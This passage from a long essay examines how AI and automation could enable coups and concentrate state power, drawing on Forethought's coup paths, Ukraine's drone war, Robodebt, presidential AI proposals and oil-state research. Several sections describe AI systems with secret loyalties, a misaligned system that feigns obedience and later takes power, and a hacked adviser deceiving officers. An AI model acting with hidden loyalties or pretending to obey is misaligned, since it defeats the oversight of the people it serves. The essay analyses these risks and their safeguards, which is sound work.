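The ruler's gain also depends on being able to replace the ten. If nobody else can run the machines, S is also 10, and a defector is sure to get a place under the next ruler. The yearly payment then rises to y, and the ten can together demand $1.99 billion, leaving the ruler nothing. This gives the ruler a strong reason to automate their jobs as well.

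### How AI could enable a coup

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the extreme case, in which one person seizes a country without human supporters. They assume that AI will surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that robots will eventually be able to fully replace soldiers. They name three developments that would make a coup more likely.

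AI systems have singular loyalty when they openly obey a single leader. This can enable a coup only if they do work that the leader would otherwise need people for, and put his orders above the law when the two conflict. Such loyalty can arise without anyone planning it. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots whose developers trained them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never made clear which comes first. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so his demand for obedience can sound proper.

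A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Someone with enough control over the system's development would have to introduce the loyalty unnoticed, and it would have to survive every test until the system was in a position of power. In simple demonstrations, researchers have already shown that AI systems can hide their aims. A 2025 paper judged that secretly doing this to a prominent system would be very difficult because it would take too much work by too many people. The paper predicts that this protection will weaken as AI takes over that work.

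The third is exclusive access to powerful capabilities, which can help a plotter even if no army or ministry uses AI. The plotter needs a large lead over everyone who might stop the plot, and must keep it long enough to act. Such a lead could arise if high costs reduce the number of leading AI projects, if a government merges them, or if executives and officials reserve the best systems for themselves. Most of the advantage disappears if opponents have systems about as good.

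Forethought traces four paths through military AI and two through more familiar kinds of coup:

| Path | What must be true | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Open obedience in the armed forces | Autonomous forces are widespread and obey one leader even against the law | Enough of them answer to other people |
| Hidden loyalty in the armed forces | The developer's loyalty passes every test before deployment | Auditors have full access and comparable AI |
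| Hacking of military systems | The attacker is far ahead, and many systems share the same flaws | Defenders find and repair the flaws first |
| Secret build-up of weapons | A small group can design and make weapons quickly with almost no staff | Outsiders notice the factories and supplies |
| Dismantling of checks from office | The leader has much better AI for strategy, law and persuasion than his opponents | Courts and opposition parties still function and have good AI too |
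| Military coup with AI support | Officers rely on an AI adviser that the plotters control | Officers check its advice through other channels |

A plotter could stage a coup without automating the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Making success look inevitable helps keep those forces out. In the scenario for the last row, plotters hack the AI adviser that most officers use and have it tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support and is already over.

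The last two paths need no robot soldiers, so they could become possible earlier than the others. None of the six has happened, so the evidence for them consists of argument and invented scenarios. The paper gives conditions for a coup but doesn't measure its probability, and several of those conditions would have to hold at the same time.

### What machines did by late 2026

The war in Ukraine is the best test of how far machines can replace soldiers. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that drones carried out 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). But most drones still have human pilots. AI helps the drones navigate and recognise targets when the enemy jams their signals, but *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (UNN, 2026) reports that it cannot fully replace the operator. It does let one operator do more. *One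 pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit in which a single pilot runs a raid by five bomber drones, because the country is short of soldiers.

Ukraine's ground robots mostly transport supplies and people. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that they had carried out more than 100,000 front-line missions by 20 August 2026. In one brigade, about 95 per cent of tasks were deliveries or evacuations, and only 2 per cent were combat. Russian forces often destroy the robots, and it took seven of them to rescue one soldier who had been trapped near Russian positions for 33 days.

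Armed robots have had mixed results. Small Wars Journal describes one that held a position by itself and cost between $10,000 and $30,000, but notes that batteries and ammunition run out quickly. In November 2026, Ukraine attacked with 28 armed robots and no soldiers, and Russian drones stopped them (Axe, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, 2026). In an earlier operation, robots broke through the defences and cleared the way for infantry (The Cipher Brief, *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield*, 2026). RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that a robot that navigates for itself needs a lot of costly computing power on board, while a remotely controlled robot depends on a link that the enemy can cut.

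People still choose most targets, pilot the machines, repair them and occupy the ground. This could change quickly, because armies have reason to want drones that keep working when the link to their operators fails. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that such incentives will lead to machines replacing human targeting entirely.

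Police forces have automated much less of their use of force than of their surveillance. In 2016, police in Dallas used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman, but officers made the decision and steered the robot by remote control. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill in emergencies, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. It is also harder for a machine to arrest someone who resists, search a flat or clear a street without killing anyone than to hit a vehicle from the air. A regime willing to kill protesters could do without many of these abilities.

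Remote control already reduces the number of people who must agree to carry out an order. Xu's superiors wanted 15,000 troops in Beijing. If each operator controlled five machines, 3,000 operators could run 15,000 machines. The government could choose the operators for loyalty and station them in another province. But any of them could still refuse, and so could the people who prepare and load the machines.

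### Maintainers, disobedient machines and rival forces

An army of robots still depends on mechanics and suppliers, who could stop work. In Ukraine this dependence is heavy because the front uses up robots, batteries and spare parts so fast. But a coup can be over in two days, and a strike by mechanics might take weeks to disable the machines. A strike is therefore a greater threat to a regime fighting a long rebellion than to someone who only needs to hold a capital for a few days. Mechanics would also have less leverage if robots could do the maintenance. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour and that mass production could bring this below $1, though robots would have to become far more capable first.

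A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might obey nobody. If its disobedience is obvious, a plotter is unlikely to trust his life to it. Forethought worries more about a system that only pretends to obey. Such a system might help a leader take power and later take it from him. In that case he would not rule for long, but the coup would still have destroyed the previous government.

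Dictators have long kept separate armies, guards and secret police so that no single commander can overthrow them. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* reports that, in an uprising, forces split up to prevent coups are more likely to defect, whereas forces split up to specialise are less likely to. This is partly because soldiers try to guess which side will win and join it. Machines would do this only if their commanders told them to, so automation might let a dictator keep rival forces without these defections.

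Rival systems help a democracy only if they are really separate. If an air force and an army buy different drones that run on the same AI model, one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect both. Forethought expects this kind of dependence if one AI project gets far ahead of the rest.

### Safeguards

An AI system that refuses unlawful orders, often called law-following AI, is the closest substitute for a soldier who might have refused them. Anthropic already asks for something similar in its constitution for Claude, but a government may insist on a military version without such limits, and companies and governments have clashed over military use of AI. Forethought recommends training military AI to obey the law and having several independent groups test it in a very wide range of situations.

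A coup often begins with a dispute about what the law is. For example, a president may declare an emergency and a court may rule that he cannot, and an AI soldier or police officer would then have to choose which to obey. If it follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, that person gains enormous power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading of the rules, a clever lawyer may find a loophole. Forethought discusses all three options and does not find a safe one.

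Xu's trial shows a further limit of law-following AI. His main objection was moral and practical, and the military court treated the refusal itself as the crime. A machine that followed the law as that court understood it would have obeyed the order. Law-following AI can protect a constitution that already restrains the government, but it offers little to people whose ruler writes the laws. A simpler rule would forbid autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that human soldiers would have to deal with any uprising. Forethought proposes this rule more tentatively. International talks on autonomous weapons have concentrated on war rather than repression at home. The rule also has hard cases, but it leaves less to interpretation than "obey the law".

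Audits for hidden loyalties have some experimental support. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. Only the three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it. The result is encouraging, but the researchers deliberately made the case fairly simple, and no one was trying to obstruct the teams. Audits also have to begin inside the AI company, before an army buys anything, because compromised systems could help build or test later ones. If the company is far ahead of everyone else, outsiders may lack the tools to check its work.

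Buying from several suppliers limits the damage when an audit fails. Forethought wants enough suppliers, using systems from different AI projects, that no single subverted one could enable a coup. But Forethought also notes that a few battalions can be enough for a coup, and if three suppliers each provide a third of the robots, one subverted supplier would control far more than that. The other two-thirds would protect the country only if their commanders quickly understood what was happening and ordered them to fight. Forethought also proposes a hard-wired off-switch under human control, which would help in that situation, although plotters could also use it to disable the forces opposing them.

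Divided command is the safeguard that relies least on understanding what goes on inside an AI system. One form requires several people to approve any large operation, perhaps with a court able to veto it. This is slow, and an army at war will resent it. Another form gives each officer control of a small group of machines, so that a general can move a large force only through human subordinates. Ukraine's experience suggests that this need not slow an army down. Bidochko reports that, according to officers of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, ground robots let junior officers decide how to carry out a commander's intent without waiting for approval from above. A leader could still promote officers for their loyalty, as Marcos did, but he would need many of them, and they could still refuse orders.

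## Replacing officials, lawmakers and judges

A ruler may need soldiers to obey an extraordinary order only once, but needs officials to carry out ordinary decisions every day. Officials can resist without openly refusing, by reading a rule narrowly, delaying a case, talking to a journalist, putting an objection on record or resigning. Much of this resistance depends on discretion, the room a rule leaves an official to decide how to apply it. No legislature can foresee every case, so the people who apply its laws always have some discretion.

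Discretion can produce very unfair results that voters never chose. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by three American law professors, found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88 per cent chance before another in the same building.

It also restrains rulers. In October 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. The next official in line carried out the order, much as other officers took Xu's place in Beijing. But the departures caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned the following year. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* lists other scandals that came to light because employees spoke up, including the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. A government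 will design its AI systems to keep secrets, so by default they will not tell reporters about abuses like these.

### One interpretation everywhere at once

Officials applying the same rule make slightly different mistakes. If one AI system replaces them, people in the same situation are more likely to get the same answer, and engineers can quickly correct an error for everyone. But each error also applies everywhere, and people can no longer spot it by comparing one office's decisions with another's.

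Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in earnest in 2016, used very simple software to compare what people on benefits had reported earning with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year, so the software spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights. Suppose that someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The annual total is A$26,000, or A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The software therefore treated this person as having A$1,000 of unreported income in each fortnight on benefits, and the government demanded money back.

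Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 such discrepancies a year. The software raised that to as many as 20,000 a week. By the time the government abandoned the method, it had claimed about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people.

### The decision, the agency and the voter

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to change officials' individual decisions, the structure of their agencies and the democratic feedback that is supposed to steer both. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks.

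The usual advice has been to let AI make individual decisions alone only where the task is clear, repetitive and fairly simple. AGI would remove the technical reason for that limit, and Bullock and colleagues expect governments to give most tasks to AI by default. They think this could make decisions fairer. The US tax authority, for example, audits many low-paid workers who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for its software to open the audit automatically. Black single mothers bear much of the burden. A more capable system could take people's circumstances into account and also process the complicated returns of the rich.

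Capable AI systems could also enforce the law more strictly than anyone intended, because it was written for officers who could choose to overlook violations. Tesla programmed its self-driving software to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as many drivers do. Police often ignore this in human drivers, but in 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall the software.

AI could fill an agency's existing posts one by one, or a single system could do all the work by running as many copies of itself as it needed. Bullock and colleagues expect either approach to make the agency faster and more predictable. But they warn that very few people will make the decisions if people can control such systems and nobody has deliberately spread that control out. The single system is probably more dangerous, since separate AI officials could at least have separate instructions and records.

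Elections and public consultations are meant to correct an agency that goes wrong. AI might strengthen them through "digital twins", models of individual citizens that could comment or even vote on far more questions than people have time for. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a twin that matched a person's views 99 per cent of the time might seem a reasonable proxy. But among 10 million voters, an error of 1 per cent is 100,000 votes, which could decide a close result if the errors leaned the same way. A government that had already automated its officials, and then trained its citizens' twins, would control both the administration and the means of correcting it.

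The paper describes possible outcomes without estimating how likely they are. AI could instead weaken the state, it says, if citizens and companies adopt it faster. The paper also cites a field trial that should lower expectations. A model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist, but the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for doing so.

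### A president with an opinion on everything

The most developed argument about a particular government is in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), by a law professor who used to work in the US Justice Department. Rozenshtein argues that new technology has repeatedly expanded the power of the presidency. Lincoln ran a war by telegraph, and later presidents used radio and television to speak to voters directly. In his view, human limits held back each expansion, but AI removes these limits and American law will mostly allow this.

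| Limit on earlier presidents | How AI could remove it | Why the law may allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies were rare and ended | AI-enabled attacks create a permanent threat | Courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies |
| Agencies could not pursue every violation | Software detects and acts on all of them | The president has a duty to see that the laws are "faithfully executed" |
| Messages took people and time | AI writes to each citizen separately | Free speech law does not restrict the government's own speech |
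| Overseers had time to ask questions | Secret systems act in seconds and cannot explain why | Secrecy and deference shield national security decisions |
| One person could not direct nearly 3 million employees | A model of the president's views checks their work | Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president |

The last row matters most to Rozenshtein, because it concerns how all the other powers are used. Under the unitary executive theory, everyone who exercises executive power must answer to the president. Lawyers have argued about the theory for two centuries, but such control was impossible in practice because a president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 issues. Rozenshtein imagines a model, "TrumpGPT", trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts. Agencies would check every memo against it, and it would supply a presidential position even on matters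 the president had never considered, such as wetlands permits and organic food labels. As a modest precedent, the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model in early 2025 to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them deferred resignation.

The legal premise has since become stronger. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent and held by six votes to three that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar bodies have probably lost their protection from dismissal at will too. On the same day, however, the Court upheld that protection for the Federal Reserve's governors. It did not settle whether civil servants, who exercise most of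 the discretion that TrumpGPT would replace, can keep theirs.

A good legal reply is that commanding officials is different from changing the law they apply. *Slaughter* is about who can be dismissed. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, and under those procedures a court can throw out a decision that lacks adequate reasons. No statute recognises a model's prediction of what the president would like as a reason. Using a single interpretation also means that one successful case could undo it across the country. However, Lawfare's article, which Rozenshtein co-wrote, warns that AI systems could finish acting before a judge could stop them, and in 2025 the Supreme Court restricted judges' power to protect people who have not joined a lawsuit.

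The practical replies are stronger. A government that finds every violation still needs agents, detention beds and judges to act on them. If software flags five million people and the government can deport only half a million, somebody has to choose whom to deport. Officials would still have discretion, but it would belong to whoever ranks the list. A president who wanted to punish his critics would find that more useful than perfect enforcement, which would also fall on his supporters.

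TrumpGPT would also need people to choose its training data, write its instructions and resolve contradictions between the president's speeches. Rozenshtein suggests checking a sample of its decisions with the president, but the president has time for only a few. Much of the power taken from three million employees might go to a dozen aides rather than to him, which would still be a severe concentration of power.

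DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, thinks that Rozenshtein has the direction wrong, and that the larger change would come from one model in the Oval Office that gathers information from the whole government and advises the president. Most federal rules on AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which would not bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would still restrict surveillance of Americans, and a president may not delegate some decisions to anyone, such as whether to approve a bill.

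Rozenshtein says that today's tools, or those of the next few years, are enough for all five mechanisms. They have not yet been combined. In May 2026, he and his co-authors at Lawfare acknowledged that AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

### Announcements and delegated authority

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI avatar called Diella as a government minister that would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella does not legally hold office. DW reports that the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. The president's office told Euronews Albania that this clause assigns a function to the prime minister (*How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?*).

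More than a year later, Diella was still not awarding contracts. The economy minister aimed to bring AI into public procurement by autumn 2027, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, from the government's Media and Information Agency. In a speech the agency published as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was only now ready to start building the new procurement system. Diella was "being prepared" to help with every stage, from technical specifications to bid evaluation. According to the agency's summary, people will still make the decisions.

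Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group, as IntelliNews reported in *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The contract for Diella is not among the suspect tenders, and the accused have not been indicted. Still, software offers little protection against bribery if the people who configure it take bribes.

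The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that AI would help write its laws. A new office would link legislation to court rulings and public services, and AI would use these links to propose drafts and amendments. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by 70 per cent. The cabinet and the country's rulers still have to approve each law, but the AI could have a good deal of influence, since ministers who receive a hundred proposed amendments in a week will probably read few of them closely.

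The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* counts 3,611 AI uses in the American government's inventory for April 2026, of which 1,818 were in operation or being tested. The count doesn't show how much authority the software has in each case, because software that transcribes meetings counts the same as software that assesses claims.

| System | What it does | Who decides |
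|---|---|---|
| Diella, Albania | Started as a chatbot; its role in tenders is still in preparation | Officials |
| AI law drafting, United Arab Emirates | Proposes new laws and amendments, under a plan from 2025 | The cabinet and rulers |
| WISeR, United States | Screens requests for some Medicare treatments in six states, from January 2026 | Software can help approve; a clinician must make any refusal |
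| Risk scores, Wisconsin courts | Estimate whether a defendant will reoffend | The judge, who may not rely on the score alone |
| Court AI, China | Finds similar cases and helps draft documents | The judge, under a 2022 rule of the Supreme People's Court |
| Automated decisions, Germany | Issue some official decisions with no human involvement | The software, if a law permits it and leaves no discretion |

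Only the German software, which need not involve AI, has real delegated authority, and it attracts far less attention than Diella. Delegation can also happen without anyone authorising it. In 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and later said their staff had used AI to help draft the rulings.

### A visa overstay, from rule to appeal

Rozenshtein imagines a president who orders the Department of Homeland Security to find every foreigner who has overstayed a visa and to start enforcement automatically. Suppose the system flags a woman whose permission to stay ran out on 30 June. She has an approved extension until December, but the approval spells her surname differently.

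The law requires a visitor to leave when her permitted stay ends. Officials have to decide how the software that applies this law treats extensions, near-matches between names and missing departure records. They can prevent more mistakes than anyone later in the process, but they never see her case.

**Data.** The software finds a record of her arrival but none of a departure or extension under her name. A clerk might have tried another spelling. Unless the designers programmed the software to do the same, or to send doubtful matches to a person, nobody stops the case at this stage.

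The AI system drafts the notice that begins a deportation case. An officer can refuse to issue it, and a government lawyer can drop the case later. But an officer who has to approve 200 notices in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

**Detention.** Officers also decide whether to detain immigrants while their cases are pending. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has used software to recommend detention or release since about 2013. In 2017 the agency changed the software so that it no longer recommended release for anyone, though officers could still overrule it. According to the New York Civil Liberties Union, the share of low-risk detainees whom officers released in the New York area fell from about 47 per cent to 3 per cent. The software was not the only cause, because a new president had ordered stricter enforcement that year, but it let officials build the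 new policy into every case with one edit.

**Appeal.** If she produces her approval letter, an immigration judge can end the case. She has no right to a publicly funded lawyer, and the judge works for the Justice Department, which dismissed dozens of immigration judges in 2025 and also runs the appeals board. She can ask a federal judge to review her detention during this process, but an independent court normally reviews the deportation order only at the end.

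Even if she wins, the department may correct her record and leave the matching rule alone. This happened with Robodebt. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. An appeal might have produced a binding precedent, but the government did not appeal and kept using the method for more than two years.

### Do reviewers overrule the machine?

Many of these safeguards depend on a person who can overrule the software. From 2014, a program in Poland sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change the result, but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. Poland scrapped the system in 2019.

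In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment before setting bail. Megan Stevenson, who studied the results, found that judges often did not follow recommendations to release defendants, and that the reform's small effects faded as judges returned to their old habits.

We can't tell from either example whether the reviewers were right. There is better evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault in a child welfare system caused it to show some wrong risk scores to the staff who decide which reports to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Besides the score, staff could use the family's records and what the caller told them.

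Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested the common fear that people trust computers too much. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. In one of the experiments, they were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. But Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them.

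On this evidence, people catch errors when they have their own information and enough time, but an official who has to approve decisions quickly is a weak check. Most of these studies used scores or short recommendations, and a frontier model that writes several persuasive paragraphs may be harder to contradict. If a model of the president's views also read officials' messages for signs of disloyalty, as Rozenshtein thinks it could, most officials would be afraid to go on record as having overruled it.

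### Reasons, logs and reserved decisions

People can contest a decision only if they know what it was based on. The woman with the visa needs to read "no extension found under this name", since she can disprove it with one letter. A statement that an AI system assessed her case would be useless to her. Language models can also give a plausible reason that had little to do with the result, and Bullock and colleagues note that researchers cannot yet reliably trace how large models reach their answers. One test would be to have somebody apply the stated rule to the stated facts and cancel the decision if it doesn't follow from them.

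In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that rights to challenge AI decisions only delay the loss of human control, because people who stop making decisions lose the skill to judge them. In his simulation, such safeguards postpone the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35. These figures follow from his assumptions and are not a forecast, but the loss of skill is a reasonable worry. An agency could counter it by having staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer, which would also measure how often they and the AI disagree.

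A legislature can use logs to see who changed a rule and when, as with the edit that removed "release" from the detention software. DiNapoli suggests that Congress could refuse to fund a presidential model unless its prompts, outputs and logs are kept. The same condition could apply to agencies. Such a condition is more realistic than most new restrictions on the president, because he can veto a bill but needs the money. He could still claim secrecy or executive privilege over the logs' contents.

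Lawfare discusses whether AI tools could help Congress and the courts keep up with the executive branch, and whether the government's own systems could report abuses to Congress automatically. Nobody has shown that either would work against an unwilling president. Rozenshtein wants an inspector general for AI and a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. The congressional office looks safer, since Lawfare lists mass firings of inspectors general among the recent strains on American government. But it would also need a right to the government's data, or its AI tools would have nothing to examine.

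Germany reserves decisions for people wherever the law leaves discretion. The rule is clear, but a legislature can avoid it by writing laws that leave none. It would not necessarily have stopped Robodebt, whose calculation needed no judgement. The American Medicare pilot instead requires a clinician for every refusal. If governments applied that approach more widely, software could grant a benefit or clear a traveller, but a person would have to answer for each penalty, refusal or deportation. This would cost more and bring back some of the inconsistency of the Miami courtrooms. A government could also undermine this safeguard by giving each official more refusals to sign than anyone could read, so the law would need to limit officials' caseloads and protect them from dismissal for declining to sign.

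## States that no longer depend on their citizens' work and taxes

A ruler who replaced soldiers and clerks with machines would still have to pay for the machines. In most countries, government revenue comes largely from taxes on workers' wages and purchases. Workers can strike, hide income or emigrate, and governments have often had to make concessions to prevent this.

### How subjects bargained for rights

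In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly argues that European rulers needed money and men to fight one another, and their subjects tried to hide both. Seizing them by force was slow and expensive, so rulers bargained, and over several centuries they conceded parliaments, legal rights and eventually pensions. *Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and last, reports a similar exchange in modern Europe, where most universal suffrage laws came around major wars, when governments were asking people to fight and pay more tax. Industry also strengthened ordinary people's position, because employers came to depend on educated workers.

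Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) put more weight on the fear of revolt. They argue that frightened elites gave the poor votes instead of money because the rich could take back a promise of money once the danger of revolution had passed, whereas a vote would let the poor keep claiming their share. Earl Grey, the prime minister who widened the British franchise in 1832, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

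Von Knebel doubts that this fear was the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not more often democratic. That is a weak test, since peaceful campaigns have brought down governments more often than violent ones. Rivalry within the elite is a more serious alternative explanation. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that, even without a threat from the poor, much of Britain's elite wanted a wider franchise because it would push politicians to spend on public goods, such as sewers, rather than on favours for a few.

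The evidence on schools is also mixed. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats mass education as a response to the state's need for its citizens, citing the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. But Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars, largely to teach children to obey. Von Knebel adds that the economic gains from schooling took decades to appear and were spread across the economy, so no single factory owner had much reason to pay for it.

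India is hard to fit into any version of the theory that states grant rights in exchange for their citizens' work and taxes. It held its first election with universal suffrage in 1951–52, when less than 1% of Indians paid income tax. States' dependence on their citizens helped to produce rights in many places, but if rights also had other causes, they may survive when that dependence ends.

### When a ruler concedes

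A ruler who faces demands for schools, pensions or votes can ignore the demands, concede, or repress the people making them. Suppose he picks the option with the smallest expected loss. If he ignores the demands, he expects to lose S + qV, where S is the expected loss from strikes, q is the chance of a successful revolt and V is what he would lose in one. If he concedes, he loses C. If he represses, he loses P + D, where P is spending on police and prisons and D is the output lost because people in prison or in hiding don't work. He concedes if C is the smallest of the three.

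In this invented example, strikes would cost the ruler $6 billion a year, and a 5 per cent chance of losing something worth $40 billion a year adds an expected $2 billion. Concessions would cost $5 billion a year. Repression would cost $4 billion a year for the police and $3 billion in lost output.

| | Ignore | Concede | Repress | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | 6 + 2 = 8 | 5 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Concede |
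| Machines do two-thirds of the work | 2 + 2 = 4 | 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Ignore |
| People do all the work, but policing costs a quarter as much | 6 + 2 = 8 | 5 | 1 + 3 = 4 | Repress |
| Both changes | 2 + 2 = 4 | 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Repress |

The ruler stops conceding once machines do more than half of the work, or once policing costs less than half as much as before. If both changes happen together, it is enough for people's share of the work and the cost of policing to each fall by 30 per cent. A country could therefore reach this point while people still do most of the work.

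The example leaves out two things that favour citizens. People whom the ruler ignores may become desperate, which would raise q. AI could also make concessions cheaper, by providing medical advice or teaching at very little cost. If C fell from 5 to 1.5, conceding would be the cheapest choice in every row. But AI would make services cheaper without reducing what a ruler loses by sharing power, so a ruler might well open free clinics and cancel elections. The Gulf oil monarchies already offer their citizens something like this.

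### What oil states show

Oil revenue can pay for a government without much work or tax from its citizens. Political scientists call a state that relies on such income a rentier state, and have argued for decades about whether this makes it less democratic.

Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, concludes that oil helps autocracies last. From 1960 to 1979, autocracies with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to become democracies as those with it. Ross attributes this change to most oil-rich developing countries nationalising their oil industries in the 1970s, which gave rulers money that had gone to foreign companies. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled existing research (246 estimates from 29 studies, by Ross's count) and found a negative link between oil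 and democracy that was more than trivial but varied a good deal between regions and with countries' institutions.

The main critics object to comparing one country with another. Haber and Menaldo (2007), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, point out that researchers who do this are assuming Venezuela would have developed like Denmark without oil. Colombia seems a fairer comparison, since both countries were poor and authoritarian when Venezuela struck oil in 1917. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries from before they became major producers, in some cases for nearly two centuries, and found that growing dependence on oil or minerals had no effect on how democratic those countries were.

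Ross and a colleague argued in reply to a later version of this work that two centuries is too long a period, because the effect should appear only after rulers took control of the oil money. When they allowed for a change after 1980, they found the effect in the critics' data. The dispute over those decades has continued. Both sides may be partly right, since a high level of oil income seems to protect autocracies, while a short-term rise in it has no consistent effect.

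Declining oil production offers a more direct test, because it makes a government depend on its citizens again. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries where output peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with the average for the group. Fifteen years after it, the scores were about 9 points above that trend on a 100-point scale, and about 13 points above it in countries that peaked after 1980. Among the largest producers in that later group the rise was about 20 points, but there were only six such countries, and the difference from smaller producers is not statistically significant. Government revenue fell by about 10 per cent of GDP over ten years, while protests for democracy became more common. Other events could have coincided with the peaks, and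 the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil, but a gain of this size is hard to explain if revenue does not matter.

Ross describes a field experiment on taxes and accountability with 1,863 villagers in the Blora district of Indonesia. Villagers in a "taxation" group monitored their officials more, while those in a "windfall" group did not. This supports the idea that people watch a government more closely when it spends their own money.

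Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it puts the state's oil income into a fund from which governments are supposed to spend only the expected return. Norwegians still work and pay high taxes. Norway therefore shows that a strong democracy can take in a great deal of oil money while it still depends on its citizens, but not that it would survive losing that dependence.

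Botswana was poor when it became independent in 1966, and diamonds soon paid for much of its government. It has held regular elections ever since, but one party won all of them until 2024, when voters removed it after diamond income had slumped, and it left office peacefully. Botswana's history suggests that mineral money can coexist with elections and still help whoever is in power. Studies within several democracies have also found that local politicians stay in office longer after a windfall. In Brazil, Ross reports, windfalls also brought more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor.

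Diamonds may be less dangerous than oil, the only resource that studies consistently link to less democracy. Guyana, which also produces oil, has so far avoided the worst outcomes predicted for it. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally changed the country's politics, though production began only in 2019.

Studies disagree about how oil affects national democracies as a whole. Some find that it makes them more stable, some find no such effect, and a few find that it stabilises rich democracies and damages poor ones. The oil evidence is therefore a stronger warning about AI in existing autocracies than in Germany or Japan. It may also understate the danger, because even Saudi Arabia needs people to drive its lorries and staff its army, and a state with advanced AI might not.

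### Disempowerment without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* applies the rentier argument to AI in a section called "Misaligned States". It uses "alignment" to mean how far a system gives people what they want, whether because of elections or because the state needs its citizens.

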